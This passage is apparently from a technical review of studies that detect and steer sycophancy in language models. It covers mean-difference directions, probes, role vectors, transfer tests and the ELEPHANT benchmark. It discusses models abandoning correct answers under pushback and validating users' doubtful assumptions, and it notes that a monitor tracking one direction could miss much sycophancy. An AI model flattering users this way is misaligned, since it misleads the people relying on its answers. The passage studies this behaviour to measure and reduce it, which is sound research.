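3. Moving the activation along that direction therefore makes the model more or less sycophantic.
4. If steering works, the direction is therefore the one through which the model becomes sycophantic on its own.

A vector that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses may not represent sycophancy inside the model. The separation may be due to chance in the sample, or it may reflect something that accompanies sycophancy, such as an apology. Even if the activations contain information about sycophancy, later layers may not use it. Steering with the vector may also change the model's behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

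### Reading sycophancy before the reply

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested whether the separation is real in Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each model answered trivia questions, and the user then objected with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, distress, or an appeal to what everyone else thinks. Qwen gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the second reply, to see whether it predicted that the model would give in.

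They built the direction as a mean difference, much as in CAA. Because models give in more often on some questions than on others, they compared cases only within the same question. They used the questions that had produced both outcomes, 48 for Qwen and 40 for Llama. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in, and then averaged these differences over questions.

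Aamir and Bin Adil scored the direction by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. AUROC is 0.5 if the direction separates the two groups no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d′ is the discriminability index from the previous section. They decided in advance that a usable direction must reach 0.70, which corresponds to a modest d′ of about 0.74.

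The direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on Qwen and 0.71 on Llama when scored on the same cases that had produced it. In cross-validation, which scored each question's cases with a direction built from all the other questions, the best layer reached only 0.58 on Qwen and 0.55 on Llama.

The Qwen comparison exaggerates the drop, because the 0.81 comes from a pilot of 52 cases from 13 questions. Cross-validation on that pilot gave 0.53. In the full sample of 355 cases, the in-sample figure was 0.62 and the cross-validated figure was 0.58.

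Mean differences overfit because each example contributes a piece of itself to the average. Suppose there are n examples in each group, and every activation consists of D coordinates of pure noise. The projection of a "sycophantic" example x onto the mean difference includes its own contribution, |x|²/n. For an example from the other group, that contribution is −|x|²/n. The gap between the groups grows in proportion to D, but the random variation grows only with its square root, so the apparent separation is roughly

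d′ ≈ √(2D/n)

If activations varied equally in all of Qwen's 1,536 coordinates, a direction built from 26 examples per group would separate even meaningless labels almost perfectly, with a d′ of about 11 on those same examples. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it was visible in the pilot, where the in-sample AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. The inflation disappears on examples that weren't used to build the direction, because the direction contains no contribution from them. The same inflation can affect any d′ computed on the items used to make the vector.

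Aamir and Bin Adil also ran a null test by shuffling the outcome labels among the cases of each question, which destroys any link with giving in, and repeating the whole procedure 20 times. The threshold, two standard deviations above the average of these runs, was 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama. Qwen's direction barely exceeded its threshold, at 0.582, and Llama's fell below its own. Qwen's result is doubtful too, because 0.582 is the best of 28 layers and the threshold seems to allow for testing only one.

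Finally, they applied the same pipeline to a direction that should exist, one separating prompts that contain pushback from prompts that don't. It scored 1.00 in both models. This rules out a broken pipeline, but it doesn't show that the pipeline would detect a weak signal, because the two kinds of prompt differ in length and format and are easy to separate.

### What changes in larger models

The result at this scale doesn't hold in larger models. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) repeated the test on eight models with 568 questions and five wordings of each kind of pushback.

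| Model | Usable questions | Cross-validated AUROC | Reaches 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | no |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | no |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | no |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | yes |

Small samples weaken the evidence from both the failed and the passed tests. A direction estimated from a few dozen questions is noisy, and Qwen2.5 14B may score below the 7B model only because it gave in too rarely to provide many examples. Aamir and Bin Adil also read activations at a single token before the reply begins, whereas a persona vector averages over the whole reply, and whether the model gives in may not be determined until it has started to write. Finally, the failed tests cover only a single direction computed from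 a difference in means, so sycophancy could still have a representation that needs several directions or a curved boundary.

The passes also have a weakness, because the direction may partly detect which kind of pushback the user chose. Each model received each question once with each kind, so whenever a question produced both outcomes, the two cases also differed in the kind of pushback. On Qwen2.5 7B, plain doubt overturned the answer and distress did not on 49 questions, while the reverse happened on 15. More than half of the attention heads in that model's first layer also exceeded their individual thresholds, although Aamir and Bin Adil argue that this layer can't yet encode whether the model will give in. In response, they built a separate direction for each kind of pushback. These all pointed in broadly the same way, though some only weakly (cosines from 0.10 to 0.50 on Qwen2.5 7B).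 So the kind of pushback probably isn't the whole signal, but it could be a fair part of it.

### Readable but hard to steer

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) detected sycophancy with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and turns it into a probability. They studied Gemma-3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA, with a user who objects to the model's answer and asks if it is sure. On the residual stream at layer 15 of Gemma-3, the probe was 99.6% accurate.

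That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.66 that Aamir and Bin Adil found on the same Llama model. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. The example dialogues in Genadi and colleagues' dataset include the model's second reply, with phrases such as "My apologies". A probe applied to the activations after those words only has to detect that the model has given in, while Aamir and Bin Adil's direction had to predict it. The probe's accuracy was already high in the early layers, which also suggests that it was detecting surface wording. Aamir and Bin Adil note that the two designs differ in their materials and reading position, and say they can't tell from their data which difference matters.

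The probe's weights also give a direction, which Genadi and colleagues used for steering. When they steered in the residual stream, sycophancy sometimes fell, but it did not change steadily with steering strength, and the text often got worse. Steering in the feed-forward blocks worked no better. Steering four of Llama's feed-forward layers at once lowered the accuracy of its first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%.

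They had more success with attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They trained a probe on every head, ranked the heads by probe accuracy, and steered only the highest-ranked ones, which were mostly in the middle layers. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned after pushback.

| Intervention | Gemma-3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
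| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vector, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random vector, feed-forward block | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction, feed-forward block | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

On Llama, the probe directions in the residual stream and the feed-forward block steered the model no better than random vectors did. So even a probe with near-perfect accuracy gave a direction with no demonstrated effect beyond that of a random vector.

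The evidence for the heads is much stronger on Llama than on Gemma. The published percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions. On Gemma, the drop from 40.7% to 34.4% would then be a change from 35 of 86 answers to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. On Llama, the drop would be from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is hard to attribute to chance. Steering also doesn't seem to have simply made Llama less willing to change its answers. By the same arithmetic, it corrected 18 initially wrong answers after pushback, compared with 20 without steering.

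But the Llama result may depend on the sample. In a side experiment on a different split of TruthfulQA, with a different judge model, the same method raised the accuracy of Llama's second answers by 3.6 points, compared with 12.1 in the main test. On questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, steering the heads lowered Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, and the system prompt lowered it to 58.3%. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every attention head in the models they tested and found none in Llama 3.2 3B that scored above a shuffled-label threshold corrected for the number of heads.

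Genadi and colleagues also found that the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention over the whole dialogue. Steering the first group could plausibly help by reducing the weight of the objection. A separately built truthfulness direction made the answers more accurate but left the rate of giving in unchanged, so the sycophancy direction was not simply one for truthfulness.

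### Why a good reader can be a poor handle

A probe is trained to find whatever separates the two groups most reliably, which may not be what the later layers use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is a tendency to defer, which the later layers use to choose the answer. Its mean differs by 2 between the groups, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The second records whether the reply contains an apology. Its mean also differs by 2, but its standard deviation is only 0.2, so a probe would rely mostly on the second coordinate.

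If the two coordinates vary independently, the best linear probe weights each one by its mean difference divided by its variance, which gives 0.5 for deference and 50 for the apology. The probe would be extremely accurate, but it would point almost entirely along the apology. Moving the activation 5 units in that direction changes deference by only 0.05, compared with 3.5 for the same distance along the mean difference, (2, 2).

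Mean-difference directions can also separate activations well but steer poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B on conflicting formatting instructions, such as bulleted against numbered lists. The mean-difference direction separated the activations best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with an average of four separate probes scored 0.530.

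*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well the vector steered and the distance between the two groups of activations. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that steering effects were larger where d′ was higher, because d′ also takes the spread within the groups into account. A high d′ makes control more likely but does not guarantee it.

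### Vectors built for other purposes

If a model had a single direction for sycophancy, vectors that reduce sycophancy should resemble one another. Kelkar and colleagues tested this with vectors from a public library of roles. The library's makers built each vector by recording a model's activations while it played a role, such as a judge, and subtracting its activations as an ordinary assistant. They used no sycophancy data, though Kelkar and colleagues did use such data to choose the steering strength.

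The experiment compared vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with a CAA vector built from about 2,000 labelled pairs, using 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion. Steering added the role vectors and subtracted the CAA vector, at a strength of 2000 on Gemma 2 27B and 200 on Qwen 3 32B (for vectors of length 1). The table shows changes from the unsteered model.

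| Vector | Gemma, log-probability difference | Gemma, sycophancy rate (points) | Qwen, log-probability difference | Qwen, sycophancy rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors, roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
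| Ten random vectors, CAA's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

The role vectors achieved a large part of the purpose-built CAA vector's effect on both models. Measured by the log-probability difference, they achieved on average 68% of its effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. Measured by the sycophancy rate, the figures were about 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The Qwen figure is lower on this measure mainly because the Judge vector shifted Qwen's probabilities a good deal but changed few of its answers.

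The random vectors make the Qwen result much harder to interpret. On average, a random vector produces more than half of the CAA vector's effect on Qwen. The random vectors' effects also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83 at the CAA vector's strength. If these effects follow a normal distribution, about one random vector in seven would have at least as strong an effect as the CAA vector. On Gemma, the CAA vector's effect is about four standard deviations beyond the random average, so the direction clearly matters there.

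Other work shows that the effect of random vectors depends on the model and task. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), CAA vectors produced an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction, while random vectors of the same length produced 0.001. Vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vectors did, also had almost no effect. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered the events in generated stories, a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. One random vector is therefore too few for a control. Ten are enough to show that Qwen is sensitive to random vectors, but they give only a rough idea of how often a random vector would match a real one.

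Beating random vectors doesn't show that a vector represents sycophancy, because a vector that pushes the model towards the letter A will also beat them. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found that CAA's standardised advantage over random vectors was 4.9 with the original answer format and zero with a reversed one.

### Different directions, similar effects

The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the CAA vector, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. On Gemma, the small part of each role vector that lay along the CAA vector pointed, if anything, towards sycophancy, so it can't explain the reduction in sycophancy.

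Different vectors can have nearly the same effect on a given prompt. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability difference on that prompt, which is the direction in which the difference rises fastest. A small push αv changes the difference by about α(g · v), so two vectors with the same g · v have about the same effect. If g is (1, 1), then subtracting (1, 0) or (0, 1) lowers the difference equally, although these vectors are at right angles. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, fixing the effect on one prompt leaves v free to vary in 4,095 dimensions.

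Vectors that point in similar directions can also have different effects, so the cosine between two vectors is a poor guide to what either will do. On Gemma, the Judge and Peacekeeper vectors have a cosine of 0.65, but the Judge vector lowered the log-probability difference by 0.56, while the Peacekeeper vector lowered it by only 0.05.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extends the argument from one log-probability difference to the model's whole output. Let J be the matrix that gives the first-order effect of a change in the activation on every possible next token. If Jv₀ = 0, then to first order, adding v₀ to a steering vector doesn't change the output, so behaviour alone can't distinguish the two vectors. The argument is weaker across many prompts, because J changes with the prompt, and a v₀ that has no effect on one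 prompt may affect the output on another.

The experiments covered five traits in two models, including agreeableness but not sycophancy. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by a negligible 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This supports the claim that many vectors are interchangeable, but only if the added vector was long enough to have been able to affect the scores. Trait scores were also similar with mean-difference vectors and vectors from a different method, even for a pair that pointed in largely opposite directions. This similarity is evidence for the claim only if both vectors changed the model's behavior.

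*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) trained probes to read the assumptions a model makes, rather than sycophancy itself, and found that steering along these probes also reduced social sycophancy. At least in practice, there are several ways to reduce sycophancy.

A role's name does not reliably predict how its vector will affect sycophancy. Vectors for the agreeable roles Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator did not reliably raise sycophancy. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced it on both models, but Kelkar and colleagues had to add them on Gemma and subtract them on Qwen. Part of this reversal may arise because even random vectors make Qwen less sycophantic, so a role vector may do the same whether it is added or subtracted. Even so, an operator can't assume that the sign that works on one model will work on another.

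### Sixteen factual claims

A vector that made Qwen disagree with everything would also have done well on the opinion questions. Kelkar and colleagues therefore gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims, such as "water is a chemical element". With the Skeptic, Judge or CAA vector, Qwen gave the correct fact on all 16, as it did without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it did so on 13, and the other three replies were unclear.

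This is a very small test. A model that got 17% of such claims wrong would still score 16 out of 16 about one time in twenty. The claims were also elementary, and people rarely need an assistant to hold firm on facts as basic as 2 + 2 = 4.

The grading was lenient too. An initial keyword count had credited the CAA vector with 9 correct replies and the unsteered model with 12, partly because it misclassified correct answers as hedging or refusals. An AI reviewer then regraded the saved replies, knowing which vector had produced each one, and gave credit wherever the correct fact appeared. Some credited replies also misleadingly agreed with the user's false premise, which is close to the behaviour the vectors are meant to reduce. More than two-thirds of the saved replies had reached the 500-character limit, so the reviewer may not have seen how they ended. The result makes it unlikely that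 the steered model simply contradicts everything, but it can't show that a vector targets only sycophancy because, as *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) argues, controlling a behaviour and affecting only that behaviour are separate properties.

### The route the model takes by itself

Even a vector with strong and specific effects might work through a mechanism that the model doesn't use when it is sycophantic without steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined this in Qwen2.5 7B with a sycophancy persona vector at layer 20. Steering with this vector cut the judged sycophancy of replies from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100.

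They then ran the model under two instructions, one asking for sycophancy and one asking for the opposite, and measured how strongly it favoured a stored sycophantic answer over a normal one. Switching the instruction shifted this preference. To find what was responsible for the shift, they replaced parts of the layer 20 activations in the sycophantic run with values from the other run.

Replacing only the component along the persona vector removed 29.7% of the shift, replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. About 30% is a lot for one direction among thousands, but most of the shift depended on something else. In a similar test on refusals, restoring only the component along a refusal vector recovered 94.2% of the refusal signal that an earlier intervention had removed. The tests differ in design, so the percentages aren't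 directly comparable, but sycophancy seems to depend less on a single direction than refusal does. The sycophancy in the first test was a response to an instruction, and sycophancy that arises without one may work differently.

If a model depends on a direction to produce sycophancy, removing that direction should remove the behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found directions that, when added to neutral runs, reproduced 98% of the shift for one kind of sycophancy and 86% for another. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%, apparently because the model carries the same information in other directions.

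In their larger study, Aamir and Bin Adil deleted their direction by subtracting each activation's projection onto it at every layer. On Qwen2.5 7B, the share of correct answers that the model gave up fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). The share rose by 1.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 2.1 points on Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose direction had missed the 0.70 threshold. Both of these changes are within the range of chance.

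Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that deleting a direction reduces sycophancy when the direction passes their test by a wide margin. Three models are weak evidence for this. The interval for the 1.5B model is wide enough to include a drop of 4.8 points, so the direction that failed the test may have mattered just as much. They also didn't delete a random direction from Qwen2.5 7B, so some of the drop could be a general effect of disturbing the model. Even if the whole drop is specific to the deleted direction, about three-quarters of the sycophancy remained, and a monitor that tracked only that direction could miss much of it.

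## Transfer to other prompts and other kinds of sycophancy

An operator may not mind whether a vector matches the model's own mechanism for sycophancy, as long as it transfers, meaning that it still works on inputs unlike the ones used to build it. A new system prompt may weaken the vector. Real users want free text rather than a choice between two lettered answers. A vector built from opinion questions will also be applied when users dispute facts or want comfort. Real conversations can run to dozens of turns, while most tests stop after one or two. Researchers have tested steering fairly thoroughly under changed prompts but hardly at all in long conversations.

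### Changed prompts

In their study of 40 datasets, Tan and colleagues also changed the prompt between building a vector and using it. Their standard system prompt described a helpful, honest and concise assistant. They either replaced it with an instruction about the trait or put that instruction in front of the user's question. For sycophancy, the instruction was either "You are a sycophant" or "You are not a sycophant".

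They tried four combinations of prompts for building and using the vector. In two, they built it under the standard prompt and used it where the user's message either asked for the trait or rejected it. In the other two, which were harsher tests, they built it under a system prompt that asked for the trait and used it where the user's message rejected it, or the reverse. They rescaled all the vectors to the same length so that none would seem better just because it was longer.

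Most vectors kept working when the prompt changed. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability under the original prompt and under changed prompts was 0.89 on Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 on Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially on Qwen, and on some datasets it was much weaker than the original steerability would suggest. Tan and colleagues conclude that vectors often carry over well, but that several are brittle under reasonable changes to the prompt.

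A rank correlation only compares orderings, so it would still be a perfect 1 if every vector lost half its effect. Datasets that hardly respond to steering under any prompt also push it up. A second measure, relative steerability, compares the imported vector with one made for the new prompt:

s_rel = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

Here v_A and v_B are the vectors built under prompts A and B, and both slopes come from steering under B. If v_A has a slope of 0.6 and v_B a slope of 1.2, the relative steerability is 0.5. A ratio of 1 doesn't necessarily mean that steering works, since both vectors may be weak. Tan and colleagues left out cases with a reference slope below 0.25, where the ratio would be mostly noise.

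Relative steerability tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts, though the link was weak. The rank correlation between the gap in behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen. The link is still inconvenient, because operators often want to steer a model when its usual behaviour is far from what they want. A sycophancy vector built under a neutral system prompt might lose some of its effect under a prompt that makes the model more sycophantic.

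These tests used blunter instructions than most real prompts, since few people tell an assistant to be sycophantic. That made the tests severe, but they were narrow because the questions, their language and the multiple-choice format all stayed the same. Sycophancy was also only one of the 40 datasets, so we can't tell from the correlations whether its vector is one of the brittle ones.

How people access a model may also matter. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared models' responses to the same posts about personal conflicts in their chat interfaces and through their default APIs, and found different rates of social sycophancy. The baseline level of sycophancy in a product may therefore differ from the level in the bare model on which a vector was tested.

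Some evidence covers new topics, but it concerns detecting sycophancy rather than steering it. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain et al., 2026) trained classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it answered opinion questions, then tested them on scenarios about culture, office life and policy outside the United States. An ordinary contrastive classifier's accuracy fell from 98.3% to between 90.0% and 96.7%, while the paper's own method stayed at 98.3% or above. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 60 replies, so the largest gap is six replies. The model was also instructed to make its replies more sycophantic, less sycophantic or neutral, and such exaggerated replies may be easier to classify than ordinary ones.

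### From lettered answers to free text

Panickssery et al. and Yang et al. both built their vectors from multiple-choice questions, and both sets of results looked better on free text than on multiple-choice questions. The change of format therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to transfer, but the free-text tests used only 50 and 20 prompts.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that free text is the setting that ultimately matters. They used multiple choice because free text is hard to score objectively, and they rely on earlier findings that the two formats generally agree. Those findings concern average effects, so they don't show that an input that reverses the vector's effect in one format will also do so in the other. Measuring how often the reversals match would require steering the same prompts in both formats.

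### Between factual and opinion sycophancy

Baez and colleagues tested whether a vector for one kind of sycophancy works on another, using factual and opinion conversations with the same structure. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, such as that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view, such as that museum curators are turning art history into marketing, and the assistant disagrees or stays neutral. In both, the user then objects with a stock phrase. GPT-5-mini wrote everything up to the objection, and the model under test wrote only the final reply.

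The shared structure rules out a change of format as the cause of any failure to transfer. It also makes the test easier than many real cases. Both vectors come from a model responding to pushback, whereas a CAA vector comes from questions that include the user's opinion but no pushback.

Baez and colleagues built a mean-difference vector for each kind of sycophancy, scaled it to length 1, and added it at the newest token while the model wrote its reply. They steered Gemma 3 12B at layer 18 and Llama 3.1 8B at layer 10. The table shows how many percentage points the sycophancy rate moved over the range of steering strengths they tried. They used only strengths at which the judge could classify at least 90% of the replies as sycophantic or not.

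| Model | Sycophancy measured | Vector of the same kind | Vector of the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | factual | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | opinion | 80 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | factual | 22 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | opinion | 59 | 19 |

On Gemma, the factual and opinion vectors had almost the same effect on each kind of sycophancy. On Llama, the opinion vector had half the effect of the factual vector on factual sycophancy, and the factual vector had about a third of the effect of the opinion vector on opinion sycophancy. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was +0.84 on Gemma and −0.11 on Llama. The cosine similarities alone would be weak evidence that the two kinds of sycophancy are more closely related in Gemma than in Llama, but the steering results also support this.

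Even the 11 points on Llama may be an overestimate. The gap between the highest and lowest rate can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce some gap. A linear fit to steering strength explained only 52% of the variation in the rate, compared with at least 92% in every other case. The ranges include both increases and decreases in sycophancy, so an operator who only subtracts the vector would reduce it by less than the full figure. Baez and colleagues also chose each layer by how well it worked with vectors of the same kind, which gives those vectors an advantage.

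Linear probes also transferred better on Gemma than on Llama. On Gemma, a probe trained on factual conversations had an AUROC of 0.98 on other factual conversations and 0.91 on opinion ones. On Llama, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.61. When probes trained on opinion conversations were tested on factual ones, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 on Gemma and from 0.92 to 0.70 on Llama.

Similar wording could explain part of Gemma's good transfer. A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on factual conversations and 0.91 on opinion ones, almost as well as the probes. In one example of each kind, Gemma gives in by telling the user he is right to challenge it or to push back. A vector that mostly controls such phrases would lead the judge to record less sycophancy in both kinds of conversation. Llama's replies were harder to classify from the text alone (0.88 and 0.84).

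Baez and colleagues also plotted the activations of each model's final layer. The factual and opinion examples overlapped on Gemma but lay further apart on Llama. These plots add little, because a separate probe distinguished factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly in both models, as one would expect when the conversations cover different subjects.

Two models are too few to show what makes the directions align. Equal rates of the two kinds of sycophancy don't explain it, since Gemma gave in on 74.0% of the factual conversations it clearly answered one way or the other, but on only 25.9% of the opinion ones. Developers would have to measure transfer on each model. Similarly, role vectors can need opposite signs on different models.

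### Two vectors with separate strengths

If one vector doesn't cover both kinds of sycophancy, an operator can add two. Baez and colleagues tried this on Llama, giving the factual vector v_f and the opinion vector v_o separate strengths:

h' = h + α_f v_f + α_o v_o

Two separate vectors reduced both kinds of sycophancy further than a single vector built from examples of both. The lowest rates with separate vectors were 9% for factual and 7% for opinion sycophancy, compared with 11% and 14% with the combined vector. These figures exclude settings at which the judge could no longer classify enough of the replies.

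The geometry explains why a combined vector is a worse compromise on Llama than it would be on Gemma. Suppose that v_f and v_o both have length 1 and the combined vector points halfway between them. A push of length 1 along the combined vector then moves the activation along each of the original two by

√((1 + c) / 2)

where c is their cosine similarity. For Gemma, with c = 0.84, this is 0.96, so little is lost. For Llama, with c = −0.11, it is 0.67, and the operator has to push about one and a half times as hard to get the same movement along each vector. Two vectors of equal strength would have the same problem, because their sum points in the same direction as the combined vector. The benefit comes from being able to weight them unequally.

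Searching over two strengths also makes the comparison somewhat uneven. The search includes settings that closely match the combined vector, so it can hardly do worse, and trying more settings improves the best result by luck. The two-point gain on factual sycophancy could easily be chance, but the seven-point gain on opinion sycophancy looks more reliable.

The two minima may also come from different pairs of strengths. If reaching 9% requires a strong push along v_f and reaching 7% requires a strong push along v_o, an assistant would have to recognise which kind of disagreement it was in to achieve both. Many real disagreements mix the two kinds, as when a user defends a political view with a false statistic.

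### What *ELEPHANT* measures

Social sycophancy differs more from the opinion items than factual sycophancy does, because the user often makes no claim that the model could accept or reject. *ELEPHANT* measures four aspects of it. Validation means affirming the user's feelings or perspective. Indirectness means hedging where clear advice would help. Framing means accepting the assumptions built into a message, for instance when a user blames a failed romance on working too hard on self-improvement. Moral sycophancy means siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking.

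The test uses 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 3,777 statements that rest on doubtful assumptions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that these 2,000 posters did behave badly. For moral sycophancy, the test uses 1,591 conflicts in which the original poster was in the right, and GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view.

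GPT-4o also judges whether each reply shows validation, indirectness or framing. The score for each is the model's rate minus the rate among people who answered the same prompts:

S = (1/|P|) Σ [s_model(p) − s_human(p)]

Here P is the set of prompts, and s is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 means the model shows the behaviour as often as people do. For the statements with doubtful assumptions, which have no human replies, the benchmark subtracts 0.5 instead. On the requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies on average, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

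The human comparison means that steering shouldn't reduce validation to zero. When *ELEPHANT* told Llama 3.3 70B to reduce these behaviours where appropriate, the model's framing score on the advice requests fell to −0.60. Since people accept the framing 60% of the time, the model must have been challenging nearly every user.

Moral sycophancy is scored differently, by the share of conflicts in which the model tells both parties they did nothing wrong. The average was 48%. A model that blamed everyone would get a perfect 0, so a lower score under steering would be weak evidence of less sycophancy unless the model still cleared the party who was in the right.

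### Steering on feelings and conduct

The closest thing to a direct test is in *ELEPHANT*, which evaluated two publicly released Llama models with inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that shifts the activations of selected attention heads toward truthful answers. Earlier work had found that ITI reduces sycophancy about explicit claims. The table compares the two models' scores with those of ordinary Llama models of the same sizes. On every measure, a score closer to 0 means less sycophancy.

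| Measure | 8B | 8B with ITI | 70B | 70B with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, advice requests | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Indirectness, advice requests | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Framing, advice requests | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Validation, poster at fault | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Indirectness, poster at fault | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Framing, poster at fault | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
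| Framing, doubtful assumptions | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Clears both parties | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Steering left the 8B model about as sycophantic as before on most measures. Its one large improvement, on clearing both parties, is unreliable because the steered model gave no verdict on most of the prompts. The 70B model changed much more, with its validation rate on the advice requests falling from about 78% to 40%.

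Although the same 70B model had become less comforting, it accepted users' doubtful assumptions more often, in about 90% of cases instead of 81%. Accepting such assumptions is arguably the more harmful part of social sycophancy. The model also still cleared both parties of blame in 62% of conflicts.

These results have two limits. First, the comparison is fair only if the released models and the ordinary ones are based on the same versions of Llama. Second, ITI uses a direction for truthfulness, which Genadi and colleagues showed isn't the same as a sycophancy vector.

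*ELEPHANT* also describes some of its fine-tuning as steering. The method, direct preference optimisation, changes the model's weights by training it on pairs of better and worse replies, so the results aren't evidence about steering vectors. They do show that the parts of social sycophancy don't all change together. An 8B model trained to validate less had a validation score of −0.12 on the advice requests, but its framing score was still 0.27.

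Bohacek and colleagues used the *ELEPHANT* judges to score steered replies, but only to 50 opinion questions of the kind used to build CAA vectors, so the study does not test transfer to other kinds of prompts. They combined validation, indirectness and framing into one score from 0 to 1 and left out moral sycophancy because the prompts contain no conflicts between people.

Persona vectors scored 0.43, where lower is better, and the best version of the paper's new method scored 0.33. The new method has the model rewrite each reply to be more and more sycophantic, finds internal features that grow at every step, and suppresses them. The better of two system prompts also scored 0.33. The comparison gives no average score for the unsteered model, so it's unclear how much the persona vector helped, if at all. The new method's 0.33 was the best result from ten versions, and with 50 prompts its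 lead over the persona vector is only about two standard errors.

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* reduced social sycophancy by steering, but it used directions that represent a model's assumptions. Nobody seems to have published a test of a standard sycophancy vector, built by CAA or from a persona description, on emotional-support conversations or a large set of messages about users' feelings or conduct. One of Yang and colleagues' 20 prompts, from the man with the weak wedding toast, comes close, but a single prompt provides little evidence.

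Results on opinion items can't show how steering affects replies to worried users, because on those items the model can avoid sycophancy by disagreeing. Someone who writes that a friend hasn't replied for a week may not have stated an opinion, and a good reply doesn't need to disagree. It might acknowledge the worry and then point out that the friend could simply be busy. A vector that pushes the model away from agreement might remove the acknowledgement, add an unnecessary objection, or have no effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that mean-difference vectors can also suppress agreement with true statements, and a user in distress may need the model to agree that a fear is reasonable.

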